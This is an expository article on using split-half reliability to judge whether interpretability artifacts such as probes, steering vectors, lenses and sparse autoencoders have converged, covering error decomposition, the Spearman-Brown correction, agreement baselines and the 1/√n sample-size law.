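# Split-half reliability as a convergence test for probes, steering vectors, lenses and sparse dictionaries

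## What is fitted, and why a second fit can differ

Interpretability researchers usually study the numbers a language model computes between its input and output by fitting a simpler object to them, such as a classifier that picks out angry messages or a dictionary of recurring patterns. The fitted object depends on the text the researcher ran through the model. A colleague who used another sample of the same kind of text would get a somewhat different object, and if the difference is large, neither of them should rely much on the details.

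Split-half testing measures that difference without a second sample. The researcher divides the data in two, fits the artifact separately on each half, and compares the results. The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it to estimate the reliability of mental tests, meaning how closely a repeated measurement would match the first. Applying it to a language model requires knowing what each artifact estimates and what besides the data could make two fits disagree.

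### The artifacts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers these layers compute. Most of the artifacts below come from one set of activations, the residual stream, which has one vector, often several thousand numbers long, at each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the residual stream at a given layer equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Layers can also bring in information from earlier positions, so a change at one position can affect every later one. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and uses these scores to predict the next token.

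A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records the activation vector h at a chosen layer, and fits weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and trained them separately, leaving the model unchanged. For a yes-or-no label, the weights form a single vector, so the probe also defines a direction in activation space.

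A steering vector is a direction too, but researchers add it to the activations while the model generates text, to push the output towards some behaviour. They usually compute it from contrast pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes one type of dataset in which both members of a pair pose the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one for the wanted behaviour and one for its opposite. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations on the wanted and opposite members, the steering vector is the average of h₊ − h₋ over all the pairs.

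Lenses turn an intermediate residual-stream vector into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the model's own unembedding matrix to the vector, skipping the remaining layers. This involves no estimation, so a second logit lens for the same model is identical to the first. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) puts the logit lens in one framework with the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders, and the logit lens is the only one of the four that needs no training data. However, middle layers may encode information in a different format from the one the unembedding matrix was trained on.

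The tuned lens corrects for this. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) insert a trainable matrix and offset before the unembedding, one set per layer. They train these to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. With a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the matrix for one layer has nearly 17 million entries, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector.

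The Jacobian lens also has one matrix per layer, but these matrices are not trained. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compute derivatives, which measure how much a small change in each entry of the intermediate vector shifts each entry of the final-layer vector, at the same position or a later one. They then average the derivatives over positions and over 1,000 prompts. They use many prompts because the derivatives from a single prompt mix the model's general disposition to say a word with how that particular context uses the concept.

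Sparse autoencoders, the most common kind of sparse dictionary, are trained without labels. An encoder converts the activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. Training penalises the reconstruction error and enforces sparsity, either by adding a penalty on the total size of the feature activations or by keeping only the k largest and setting the rest to zero. Only a few features are then active at a time, and researchers hope each stands for one recognisable concept. People or language models label the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. Bhalla and colleagues give typical sizes of 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones.

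### The population target

The population target of a fitting procedure is the value it would reach with unlimited data from the same source. For a steering vector, the target is the expected difference between h₊ and h₋ over all pairs the source could supply. Im and Li prove that this vector minimises the mean squared distance between the shifted negative activations and their positive partners. For a Jacobian lens, the target is the expected matrix of derivatives, which is estimated from the 1,000 prompts. For a probe, it is the set of weights with the lowest expected loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, extends the idea to interpretability methods in general. It defines the ideal explanation as the one that minimises expected error over a stated distribution of questions about the model, and treats the result of applying a method to finite data as an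 estimate of that explanation.

The target depends on the procedure as well as the source. Some researchers take the first principal component of the pair differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, instead of their mean. Im and Li consider an idealised dataset in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean recovers that vector, but the principal component is undefined because the differences do not vary.

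What the researcher wants is usually a third thing, for instance the direction along which the model represents sentiment. The gap between the fit and that goal has two parts:

fit − goal = (fit − population target) + (population target − goal)

If the procedure has no randomness of its own, the first bracket is sampling error, which comes from having a finite sample and shrinks with more data from the same source. The second bracket is systematic error, which more data does not reduce. Suppose the pleased messages in a sentiment dataset tend to be longer than the annoyed ones. The mean difference then contains a mixture of sentiment and length, and a million such pairs would only estimate that mixture more precisely. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, guard against this by building a separate direction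 from long and short texts and measuring its overlap with their sentiment direction. *Dead Salmons* describes two other ways systematic error can arise. There may be no artifact of the permitted form that fits the model well, or the measured quantity may not be the one in the claim, as when a researcher reports that a probe can decode a concept and concludes that the network computes it.

Comparing lenses fitted on two halves of one corpus gives no information about the choice of corpus, because both halves share a target. Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses on held-out pretraining data where they could get it. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation sets, so for those models they used text from the Pile, a public collection. Their GPT-2 lens therefore estimates a target defined by Pile text. More Pile text brings the lens closer to that target, even if GPT-2's own training text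 would define a different one.

Lastly, two fits on exactly the same data can differ because training began from different random numbers or took the examples in a different order. This is called seed variance. *Dead Salmons* groups variation across seeds, datasets and hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses) together as estimation error. That is too coarse for somebody deciding whether to collect more data, since more data reliably reduces only the variation that comes from sampling. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular task. It more usefully distinguishes variation caused by resampling the dataset from variation caused by changing the method.

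### More examples or more training steps

"Converged" can mean that more training steps on the same data no longer change the artifact, or that more data would no longer change it. A probe trained on 50 examples until it converges in the first sense may still be far from its population target.

Published training curves often don't separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of more data. Belrose and colleagues trained each tuned lens for 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens, about 65.5 million tokens if no text repeats. When every step uses new text, steps and data increase together, so a loss curve that flattens could reflect either. Belrose and colleagues also lowered the learning rate steadily over those 250 steps, so the lens would have changed less and less towards the end in any case.

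The number of training steps can by itself change a probe's direction. When the activation vector has more entries than there are examples, a flat boundary can practically always separate the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels are. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that logistic regression, the standard way to train a yes-or-no probe, then has no finite solution unless the researcher adds a penalty on large weights. The weights keep growing as the loss falls towards zero. Their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, but the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/log t in the number of steps t, so halving the distance left at step 1,000 takes roughly a million steps. Im and Li show that the first step from zero weights points close to the mean difference. On one fixed sample,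 a probe can therefore drift from something like a steering vector to the widest-margin direction, depending on when the researcher stops training. A penalty on the squared weights removes this particular ambiguity by giving the problem a single finite solution.

### Averages, one optimum, many optima

Mean-difference steering vectors and Jacobian lenses are averages, computed without training or a random seed. The same data always gives the same result, so any difference between the results from two halves of the data is sampling error.

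Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so, as Alain and Bengio point out, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. With a penalty on the weights, the loss has a single minimum, and every run that continues long enough reaches it regardless of the seed. Two half-fits then differ because of sampling error and any unfinished training, and the researcher can check for unfinished training by training longer. The tuned lens comes close to this case, since its loss would be convex without the normalisation step that the model applies before the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues start every lens from the identity matrix, so the order of the data is the main source of randomness.

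The loss of a sparse autoencoder is non-convex and has many low points. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which the data contains two orthogonal features and the dictionary has room for two. In the good solution, each dictionary feature responds to one underlying feature, and the loss is zero. But training can also stop at a solution where the first dictionary feature responds to both, the decoder returns their midpoint each time, and the second dictionary feature never activates. The loss there is 1, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it.

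The good solutions are also not unique. Swapping two dictionary features doesn't change the reconstruction, so feature 17 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 4,002 in another, and a comparison has to begin with feature matching, which pairs each feature with its closest counterpart. Tang and colleagues also show that a dictionary with more entries than the data has underlying features can reach zero loss in several different ways, some of which recover none of the true features. In that case the population target is a set of solutions, and the seed determines which one a fit reaches, even with unlimited data. Disagreement between two half-fits mixes sampling error with seed variance, so the researcher needs two fits on the same data with different seeds as a control.

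### The test in four steps

Said and colleagues apply the test to sentiment directions, using contrast pairs that each contain a pleased and an annoyed message on the same topic. The general procedure is modeled on theirs.

1. Split the data at random, keeping related items together. Their evaluation set has fifteen topics with four pairs each, and every split puts seven whole topics on one side and eight on the other. A topic with pairs in both halves would make the two fits look more alike than fits on two independent samples.
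2. Fit the artifact on each half with identical settings. They fix the layer beforehand, using ten other topics, so that the choice of layer does not depend on the data in the test.
3. Compare the two fits. For directions they use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and they average it over 100 random splits. They train their probes on rescaled activations, so they convert the weights back to the original scale first.
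4. Infer the error of the full fit. Each half contains only half the data, so the agreement r between halves understates how well two full-sized fits would agree. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1+r), makes the correction under certain assumptions.

The inference does not require knowing the population target, T. If the sampling errors of the two halves are a and b, the fits are T + a and T + b, and their difference is a − b. The subtraction cancels T and any systematic error with it, so high agreement is not evidence of validity (whether the artifact captures what the researcher takes it to capture). The cancellation assumes that both halves have the same T. Two runs of a sparse autoencoder may approach different solutions, and their difference then also includes the difference between those solutions.

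## Split-half reliability, from mental tests to fitted vectors

Psychologists also have to judge measurements without knowing the correct answer. Someone who gets 40 of 60 questions right on a vocabulary test might get 37 or 43 on another 60 questions of the same kind, and nobody can observe the average that person would reach over unlimited testing. Classical test theory, which goes back to work that Charles Spearman published in 1904, treats every observed score X as a true score T plus an error E:

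X = T + E

The true score is the average over those imagined repetitions, so the errors average out to zero and do not correlate with the true scores. Across a group of test-takers, the variances of T and E therefore add up to the variance of X. Reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

At a reliability of 0.8, error accounts for a fifth of the variation. The same test is less reliable in a group whose members are more alike, because var(T) is smaller while var(E) stays the same.

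T can't be observed, but we can estimate the ratio from two equivalent versions of a test. If the errors on the two versions are unrelated, the scores have only T in common, so their covariance is var(T). Dividing by var(X), which is the same for both versions, gives their correlation, which is therefore equal to the reliability.

### From half a test to a whole one

A second version of a test takes time to write and to sit, so psychologists often split one test and correlate scores on the two halves, such as the odd- and even-numbered questions. This gives the reliability of a test half as long as the real one. Spearman and William Brown separately published a correction for the difference in length in the same 1910 volume of the *British Journal of Psychology*.

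Let V be the variance of the true scores and e the error variance of one half. The halves correlate at r = V/(V + e). The full score is the average of the two half scores. Averaging leaves V unchanged, but the average of two unrelated errors has only half the variance, e/2. The reliability R of the full test is therefore

R = V / (V + e/2) = 2r / (1 + r)

where the last step substitutes e/V = (1 − r)/r. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.6. If the variance of a half score is 1, then V is 0.6 and e is 0.4. The full test has a true variance of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.2, so its reliability is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For a test k times as long as the one with reliability r, the same argument gives kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Getting from 0.75 to 0.9 would take a test three times as long.

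The derivation assumes that the two halves are comparable, with the same true scores and the same error variance, and that their errors are uncorrelated. A bad night's sleep lowers a person's score on both halves, so it counts as part of the true score and makes the correlation too high. If one half tests arithmetic and the other vocabulary, the correlation is too low.

### Averaging over the possible splits

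The result depends on which split the researcher chooses. For example, suppose a test has six questions, three on arithmetic and three on vocabulary, each with variance 10. Two questions have covariance 6 if they test the same subject and 1 if they don't. Ten splits put three questions in each half. The split that separates the subjects gives a corrected reliability of 0.24, and each of the other nine gives 0.77. The average is 0.72.

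Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach popularised in 1951, gives this average without any splitting. If ρ is the average covariance between questions divided by their average variance, then for n questions alpha = nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Here ρ is 0.3, so alpha is 0.72. (When the halves have unequal variances, alpha is the average of a slightly different split-half coefficient.) Six questions on a single subject, with a covariance of 3 between each pair, would also give 0.72, so we can't tell from alpha whether a test measures one thing.

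With fitted artifacts, researchers usually refit on many random splits and average the results. They differ in when they apply the correction. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), which concerns the best score a model could reach on noisy brain recordings, gives an estimator that corrects each split's correlation and then averages. Said and colleagues average the cosines first and then correct. If two splits give 0.4 and 0.8, correcting first gives 0.73 and averaging first gives 0.75. The gap shrinks as the splits' values get closer together.

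### What happens as a test gets longer

Textbooks usually derive the Spearman-Brown formula for interchangeable questions, which real tests don't have. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2024) shows that reliability still approaches 1 at the formula's rate as a test gets longer, however many different abilities the questions measure. The proof assumes that the test constructor draws questions at random from an unlimited pool, that the errors are uncorrelated, and that the variances are finite. As the number of questions n grows, each person's average true score approaches their average over the whole pool, while the variance of the average error falls in proportion to 1/n. The exception is a pool on which everyone has the same average true score, where reliability goes to 0.

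The formula is less accurate for short tests. Ellis and Sijtsma simulated tests of up to 50 questions drawn from pools of 1,000, and used the formula to predict the reliability of longer tests from shorter ones. The predictions were too high by at most about 0.02 when the questions measured one ability, but by up to 0.12 when they measured five.

The theorem also means that a high reliability may show only that a test has many questions. Personality tests typically reach about 0.80 and intelligence tests about 0.95, and Ellis and Sijtsma attribute both figures to when the test constructors stopped adding questions. Similarly, almost any averaged artifact will reach a split-half agreement near 1 with enough prompts.

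### Prompts as questions, coordinates as test-takers

An "item" in this theory can be any component of a measurement, such as a moment in time or a rater, so it can also be a prompt. For a steering vector, the correspondence looks like this:

| Mental test | Steering vector |
|---|---|
| Question | Contrast pair |
| Test-taker | Coordinate of the vector |
| Test-taker's score | Average difference at that coordinate |
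| True score | The same coordinate of the population target |
| Error | Sampling error at that coordinate |
| Correlation between halves | Cosine between half-fits |

A cosine is a correlation computed without subtracting the mean, so squared length replaces variance in the formula.

Things other than coordinates can serve as the test-takers. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) measures an effect for each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) on both halves of a corpus and correlates the results across heads. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026), the test-takers are the 210 off-diagonal entries of a matrix, and the average correlation between halves is 0.956, or 0.977 after correction. For a probe, the test-takers can be held-out texts, each scored by both half-fits.

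Anyone setting a threshold for acceptable agreement has to specify whether it applies before or after correction. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* uses uncorrected correlations, and calls an effect reliable at 0.6 or above and unresolvable below 0.3. After correction, those cut-offs would be 0.75 and 0.46.

The analogy with mental tests is imperfect because a person may answer the same question differently tomorrow, whereas all the error in a mean-difference vector comes from the choice of prompts. Random selection of prompts is therefore essential, and the split estimates how well the vector would carry over to other prompts from the same source. Psychologists usually call this generalisability and distinguish it from reliability on a fixed set of questions.

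Unlike people, coordinates also do not vary independently. One odd prompt can shift thousands of them together, so a cosine over 4,096 coordinates is less precise than a correlation over 4,096 people. When Said and colleagues changed the fifteen evaluation topics and chose the layer again each time, the agreement for one model's Yoruba sentiment direction ranged from −0.117 to 0.275.

The correction also requires the full fit to be the average of the half-fits. This is exactly true of a mean difference when the halves are equal in size, but only approximately true of a probe, because its weights are not an average over examples. Averaging two sparse dictionaries is meaningless until their features are matched.

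For whole representations, the accuracy of the Spearman-Brown formula also depends on how the noise is distributed across directions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) considers representations of scenes averaged over several observations, such as captions. The formula is exact in this setting if the noise is spread over directions in the same proportions as the differences between scenes. But captions of the same scene also differ in word choice and sentence structure. When such noise spreads into directions where the scenes differ little, averaging raises reliability faster than the formula predicts. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and the safest check is to refit on several sample sizes.

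### How many items remain

Researchers often use part of their data to make a choice, such as which layer or features to use, and the rest to test it, so using more data for the choice leaves less for the test. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this affects split-half reliability. They wanted to find features whose activations change in a consistent direction when a prompt gets extra context, a new format or small edits. They had 15 variants of each prompt, used some to select features, and computed split-half reliability on the rest. They also computed it for the average change over all features, which requires no selection. The last column below shows the reliability that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for that average, based on its reliability at 12 variants.

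| Variants for selection | Variants for evaluation | Selected features | Average over all features | Formula's prediction for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.773 | 0.861 | – |
| 5 | 10 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.714 | 0.695 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.681 | 0.617 | 0.72 |

The average reliability over all features falls with every variant removed from evaluation, even though the features and the model stay the same, and it falls faster than the formula predicts. One possible reason is that the variants are not interchangeable, since they come from five kinds of edit with three versions each. For the selected features, going from three to five selection variants helped at first, presumably because the better choice of features outweighed the loss of two evaluation variants. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of items used to compute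 it.

### What has to stay in one half

In text data, the assumption most likely to fail is that the errors in the two halves are uncorrelated. Suppose the population target accounts for 40% of the variation in a half-fit, the particular speakers in the recordings for 20%, and everything else for 40%. If all the speakers appear in both halves, their peculiarities affect both fits, and the halves agree at 0.6. A fit on the same number of new speakers would agree with either half at only 0.4.

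The remedy is to choose a resampling unit, a group of examples that always goes into the same half. It should be the largest group whose examples share something the researcher does not want to count as signal. Mei and Ma group exact and near-duplicate prompts before dividing their safety data, and keep all variants of a prompt on the same side of the split. Sometimes the dataset lacks the information to do this properly. Said and colleagues keep topics whole, but three native authors per language wrote separate blocks of topics, and the records of who wrote what are incomplete. One author's habits can therefore appear in both halves.

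*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) shows how much the unit of the split can matter. Kuli studied Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, using recordings of ten speakers in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices. Kuli computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over 800 clips and subtracting the average for neutral speech. Directions for different emotions were quite similar when all ten speakers contributed to each. Kuli then built every direction from one half of the speakers and compared it with directions from the other half, so that no voice appeared on both sides. This removed the similarity due to shared voices, and the similarity between different emotions fell by roughly a third.

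The same comparison measures how well each emotion's direction agrees with itself across speakers. At layer 24, the angry direction's self-agreement is 0.65, and its agreement with the surprise direction is 0.60. For the happy direction, the figures are 0.60 and 0.59. The angry direction's self-agreement corrects to 0.79, which many researchers would accept, but the direction is hardly more specific to anger than to surprise. The sad direction is much more specific, with a self-agreement 0.58 higher than its agreement with the nearest other emotion.

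These margins matched the results when Kuli added the directions to the model's activations. With the text fixed, an emotion classifier gave speech steered towards anger an average probability of 0.18 for angry and 0.33 for happy. It gave speech steered towards surprise 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happy. Only the sad direction reached the level of real recordings. A useful split-half test therefore compares an artifact's two estimates with those for neighbouring concepts as well as with each other. Ten speakers are also a small sample, and if differences between voices cause most of the error, more clips from the same people will barely raise the agreement.

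### Ways to measure agreement

Cosine similarity suits single directions. It does not depend on length, which is convenient if the researcher rescales the vector before steering but misleading otherwise, since a vector twice as long shifts the activations twice as far. High cosines also make vectors seem closer than they are, since 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees and 0.99 to 8 degrees.

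For matrices such as lenses, the relative difference is ‖A − B‖/‖A‖, where the norm ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Unlike the cosine, it is sensitive to scale. If A and B have the same norm, the relative difference equals √(2(1 − cosine)), so a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a relative difference of 45%, and a cosine of 0.99 to 14%. Equally stable artifacts could therefore seem stable in a paper that reports a cosine of 0.9 and unstable in one that reports a relative difference of 45%.

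Sometimes the artifact is a set of directions and only the subspace they span matters. One half-fit might return the two axes of a plane and the other its two diagonals. Every cosine between an axis and a diagonal is then about 0.71 in absolute value, although both fits span the same plane. The researcher can instead compare the subspaces directly by writing each as a matrix with perpendicular unit columns, U and V, and computing the singular values of UᵀV. These are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces, and in this example both are 1.

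Readout agreement compares outputs, such as the labels from two probes or the top tokens from two lenses. It is often the most relevant measure, since two fits may differ only in directions that seldom appear in real activations. It needs its own baseline, because two unrelated probes that each output "no" for 90% of texts agree on 82% of them. Top tokens can also swap ranks when their scores are almost tied, which lowers agreement even when the lenses hardly differ.

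### What unrelated fits would score

A cosine between two fits is hard to interpret without knowing what cosine to expect from fits with nothing relevant in common. Activations tend to share a large component whatever the input. If two activations are c + x and c + y, where c is this shared component and x and y are unrelated and equally long, their cosine is ‖c‖²/(‖c‖² + ‖x‖²). *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.75 between random activations of the same kind in the middle layers of UniAR, a text and image generation model. On this simple account, the shared component has about three times the squared length of the rest of the activation.

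Mean-difference vectors avoid this problem because c cancels in the subtraction, but artifacts computed without a subtraction still have it. For example, tuned lenses all start as the identity matrix, so two of them agree perfectly before any training. Comparing each lens's change from the identity is a stricter test. Subtraction can also introduce a common component. Kuli uses one neutral average for all four emotions, so when the directions come from the same speakers, any error in that average enters all four directions.

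The simplest baseline is the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A vector can easily exceed this baseline and still be unreliable. For example, a split-half cosine of 0.1 is six standard deviations above chance but corresponds to a full-sample reliability of only 0.18.

Random directions are also too easy a baseline to beat, because sampling error tends to concentrate in the few directions along which activations vary most. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore also draws random directions from the eight-dimensional subspace where activations vary most. In eight dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.35, so a cosine of 0.5 between the two halves' vectors would no longer be remarkable.

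Refitting on shuffled labels goes further, since it keeps the real data and the whole fitting procedure. For contrast pairs, the researcher swaps the two members of randomly chosen pairs, refits both halves, records the cosine, and repeats this many times. The shuffled refit tests whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect, whereas drawing directions that match the activations' covariance tests whether any typical direction would produce it (*What Would Falsify It?*, 2026).

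*SteerCheck* points out that the shuffled direction can stay aligned with the real one. In the extreme case, every pair differs by exactly the same vector. Swapping the members of some pairs then shortens the average difference and may reverse it, but leaves it on the same line, so two shuffled half-fits will have a cosine of 1 or −1. Researchers should therefore keep the sign of the cosines when they average over shuffles, and compare the lengths of the vectors too.

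The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the six leading directions of word-related structure in models from different families and finds an overlap of 0.698. This looks large against the baseline of 0.025 obtained by shuffling the words. But a second baseline, which keeps the size of each word's displacement and randomises only its direction, gives 0.636, leaving about 9% of the raw overlap as evidence of shared directions.

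### Splitting coordinates instead of data

Some measures with a similar name split something else, such as the coordinates of the activations. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduces Shesha, which starts from a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and randomly divides the columns into two halves. Within each half, it computes the cosine distance between every two inputs. It then takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances and averages this correlation over 30 random divisions. In test theory, the coordinates correspond to the questions and the pairs of inputs to the test-takers.

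A high value means that either half of the coordinates is enough to recover which inputs are close together. The value depends on the coordinate system. Raju rotated one set of activations so that its axes lined up with the main directions of variation, which leaves every distance between full vectors unchanged. Shesha fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA, a standard similarity measure that rotation does not affect, stayed at 1.000. The cosine between two half-fits of a steering vector would also stay the same if both were rotated in the same way.

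Low Shesha is not necessarily a defect. DINOv2, a vision model whose representations work well on new tasks, ranked in the bottom quarter of 170 models on five of six datasets. Shesha also can't be used to tell whether an artifact needs more data, because both halves of the coordinates come from the same inputs, and anything unusual about those inputs affects both. A steering vector fitted on a handful of prompts could come from activations with a Shesha near 1 and still change substantially when refitted on different prompts.

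## The 1/√n law and how to read a convergence curve

Sampling error is how much a fit would change on new data. For an average of n examples, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a researcher who knows the error at one sample size can predict it at another. The rule holds exactly for mean-difference steering vectors and Jacobian lenses, and approximately for many probes.

### Deriving the law

Suppose a researcher averages n independent examples, such as the activation differences of n contrast pairs. Let μ be the population target and S = ‖μ‖² its squared length. Example i differs from μ by an error eᵢ, which averages to zero over the source. Let T be the expected squared length of this error, which equals the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. (T here is a variance, not a true score.)

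The error of the average is (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. Its squared length is a sum of n squared lengths ‖eᵢ‖² and n(n − 1) products eᵢ·eⱼ, all divided by n². The products average to zero because the examples are independent. The squared lengths add up to nT on average, so

expected squared error = nT/n² = T/n

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give the same formula for any distribution with a finite variance. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the number of coordinates matters only through T. Taking the square root and dividing by the length of the target gives

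relative error = c/√n, where c = √(T/S)

The constant c is the relative error of a single example. If c is 8, the error of one contrast pair is typically eight times as long as the target. With 64 pairs, the error of the average is still as long as the target, and reducing it to 10% of the target's length takes 6,400 pairs.

The Spearman-Brown correction depends on the same law. Ellis and Sijtsma note that the formula holds if and only if the error variance falls in proportion to 1/n.

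### Estimating the error from two halves

With N examples in total, each half-fit averages N/2 of them and has an expected squared error of 2T/N. The difference between the half-fits is a − b, where a and b are their errors. Since a and b are unrelated, their expected squared lengths add, giving 4T/N. The full fit is the average of the half-fits, so its error is (a + b)/2, with an expected squared length of T/N. That is a quarter of 4T/N, and therefore

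root-mean-square error of the full fit = ½ × root-mean-square difference between the halves

If the two half-fits typically differ by 20% of the target's length, each half-fit is off by about 14% and the full fit by about 10%.

A single split gives one draw of the difference, and how much the difference varies depends on how the error is spread over directions. Lugosi and Mendelson give a bound on the length of a normally distributed error. If the variance is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the length exceeds its typical value by more than 5% in at most 1% of samples. If half the variance lies in one direction, the 99% bound rises to about three times the typical value. Averaging over many splits helps only partly in that case, because every split uses the same examples.

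For averages, the researcher doesn't need to split the data. The mean squared difference between the averages of the two halves, taken over all possible equal splits, is exactly 4/N times the sample variance, Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²/(N − 1), where xᵢ is one example and x̄ is the average of all N. For a Jacobian lens, this requires only a running sum of the matrices and a running sum of their squared norms. *Making a difference in multi-data-set crystallography* describes a similar shortcut, a formula for half-data agreement that needs no random assignment and gives more precise values. Probes and sparse dictionaries still require a refit on each half.

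### The same estimate in cosines

The expected dot product of the half-fits μ + a and μ + b is S, because every term containing an error averages to zero. Each half-fit has an expected squared length of S + 2T/N. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate cosine between the halves:

r ≈ S/(S + 2T/N)

Substituting this into the Spearman-Brown formula gives

R = 2r/(1 + r) ≈ S/(S + T/N)

This is the cosine to expect between the full fit and another full-sized fit on new data. Both of those fits contain noise, whereas the population target has none, so the full fit is closer to the target than to another fit. Its dot product with the target is again S on average, but the lengths are now √(S + T/N) and √S, so

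cosine with the target ≈ √(S/(S + T/N)) = √R

For example, if the halves have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, two full-sized fits would have a cosine of R = 0.889, and the full fit has a cosine of about 0.943 with its target. The halves are 37 degrees apart, but the full fit is about 19 degrees from the target. The full fit's relative error, √(1/R − 1), is still 35%.

Structural biologists use the same conversion. Diederichs and Karplus (2013), in *Better models by discarding data?*, split repeated X-ray measurements of a crystal into random halves and use the agreement between them to estimate how well the full average correlates with the true values. In cryo-electron microscopy, *CERES* describes the usual convention, which defines a three-dimensional map's resolution as the level of detail at which two half-maps have a correlation of 0.143. At that level, the full map has an estimated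 correlation of 0.5 with the true map, because 2 × 0.143/1.143 is 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. Data with low agreement between halves can therefore still be useful. Diederichs and Karplus report that, in their test cases, including data whose halves correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 improved the final models.

*Automated map sharpening by maximization of detail and connectivity* applies the conversion separately at each level of detail. Interpretability researchers could do the same for each layer of a lens, or for groups of directions within a layer, since some parts can still be mostly noise even when the overall cosine is high.

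S can be misleading because it includes any part of the target that is the same for every example. The residual stream carries each vector forward largely unchanged, so a Jacobian lens contains something close to the identity matrix whatever the model has learned. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the documentation for a set of published lenses, reports that the lens of a randomly initialised model had a cosine of 0.509 with that of the trained model, and 0.008 after the identity was subtracted. A fixed part like this raises S but not T, which makes c look smaller. If it accounts for three quarters of S, the rest of the lens needs four times as many prompts as the whole lens to reach the same relative error.

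### How much data a tolerance requires

Solving c/√n = ε for n gives the number of examples needed for a relative error of ε:

n = (c/ε)²

The researcher can estimate c from a split of the existing data, since the formula for r implies c² = N(1 − r)/(2r). Suppose the halves of 500 contrast pairs agree at 0.80. Then c² is 62.5, and the law predicts the following:

| Contrast pairs | Cosine between two independent fits | Cosine with the target | Relative error |
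|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.800 | 0.894 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.889 | 0.943 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 18% |
| 6,250 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 5% |

These predictions are sensitive to the measured agreement. If the halves had agreed at 0.75, reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 8,300 pairs, and at 0.85 it would take about 4,400. A sample size planned from one small pilot is therefore a rough guide, and a bootstrap can estimate its uncertainty.

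The error does not reach zero at any finite sample size. Doubling the data removes 29% of the remaining error, whether you start with 100 examples or 100,000. "Converged" therefore means "within a tolerance", and a paper that reports convergence at 1,000 prompts should state that tolerance.

The right tolerance depends on the use. If the fitted vector has a cosine of 0.943 with the target, adding one unit of it moves the activations by 0.94 along the target and by 0.33 perpendicular to it. That may be accurate enough for steering but far too inaccurate for telling apart two neighbouring concepts or interpreting the tenth token on a lens's list.

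### Plotting the curve

Taking logarithms of the law gives

log(relative error) = log c − ½ log n

On a log-log plot, the error therefore falls along a straight line with slope −1/2, and a less consistent dataset gives a higher parallel line. A researcher can estimate this line without knowing the target by fitting the artifact on two disjoint subsets of n examples, for several values of n up to N/2, and measuring the difference between the two fits. The expected squared difference is 2T/n, so dividing the root-mean-square difference by √2 gives the error of one fit. Extending the line from N/2 to N predicts the error of the fit on all N examples.

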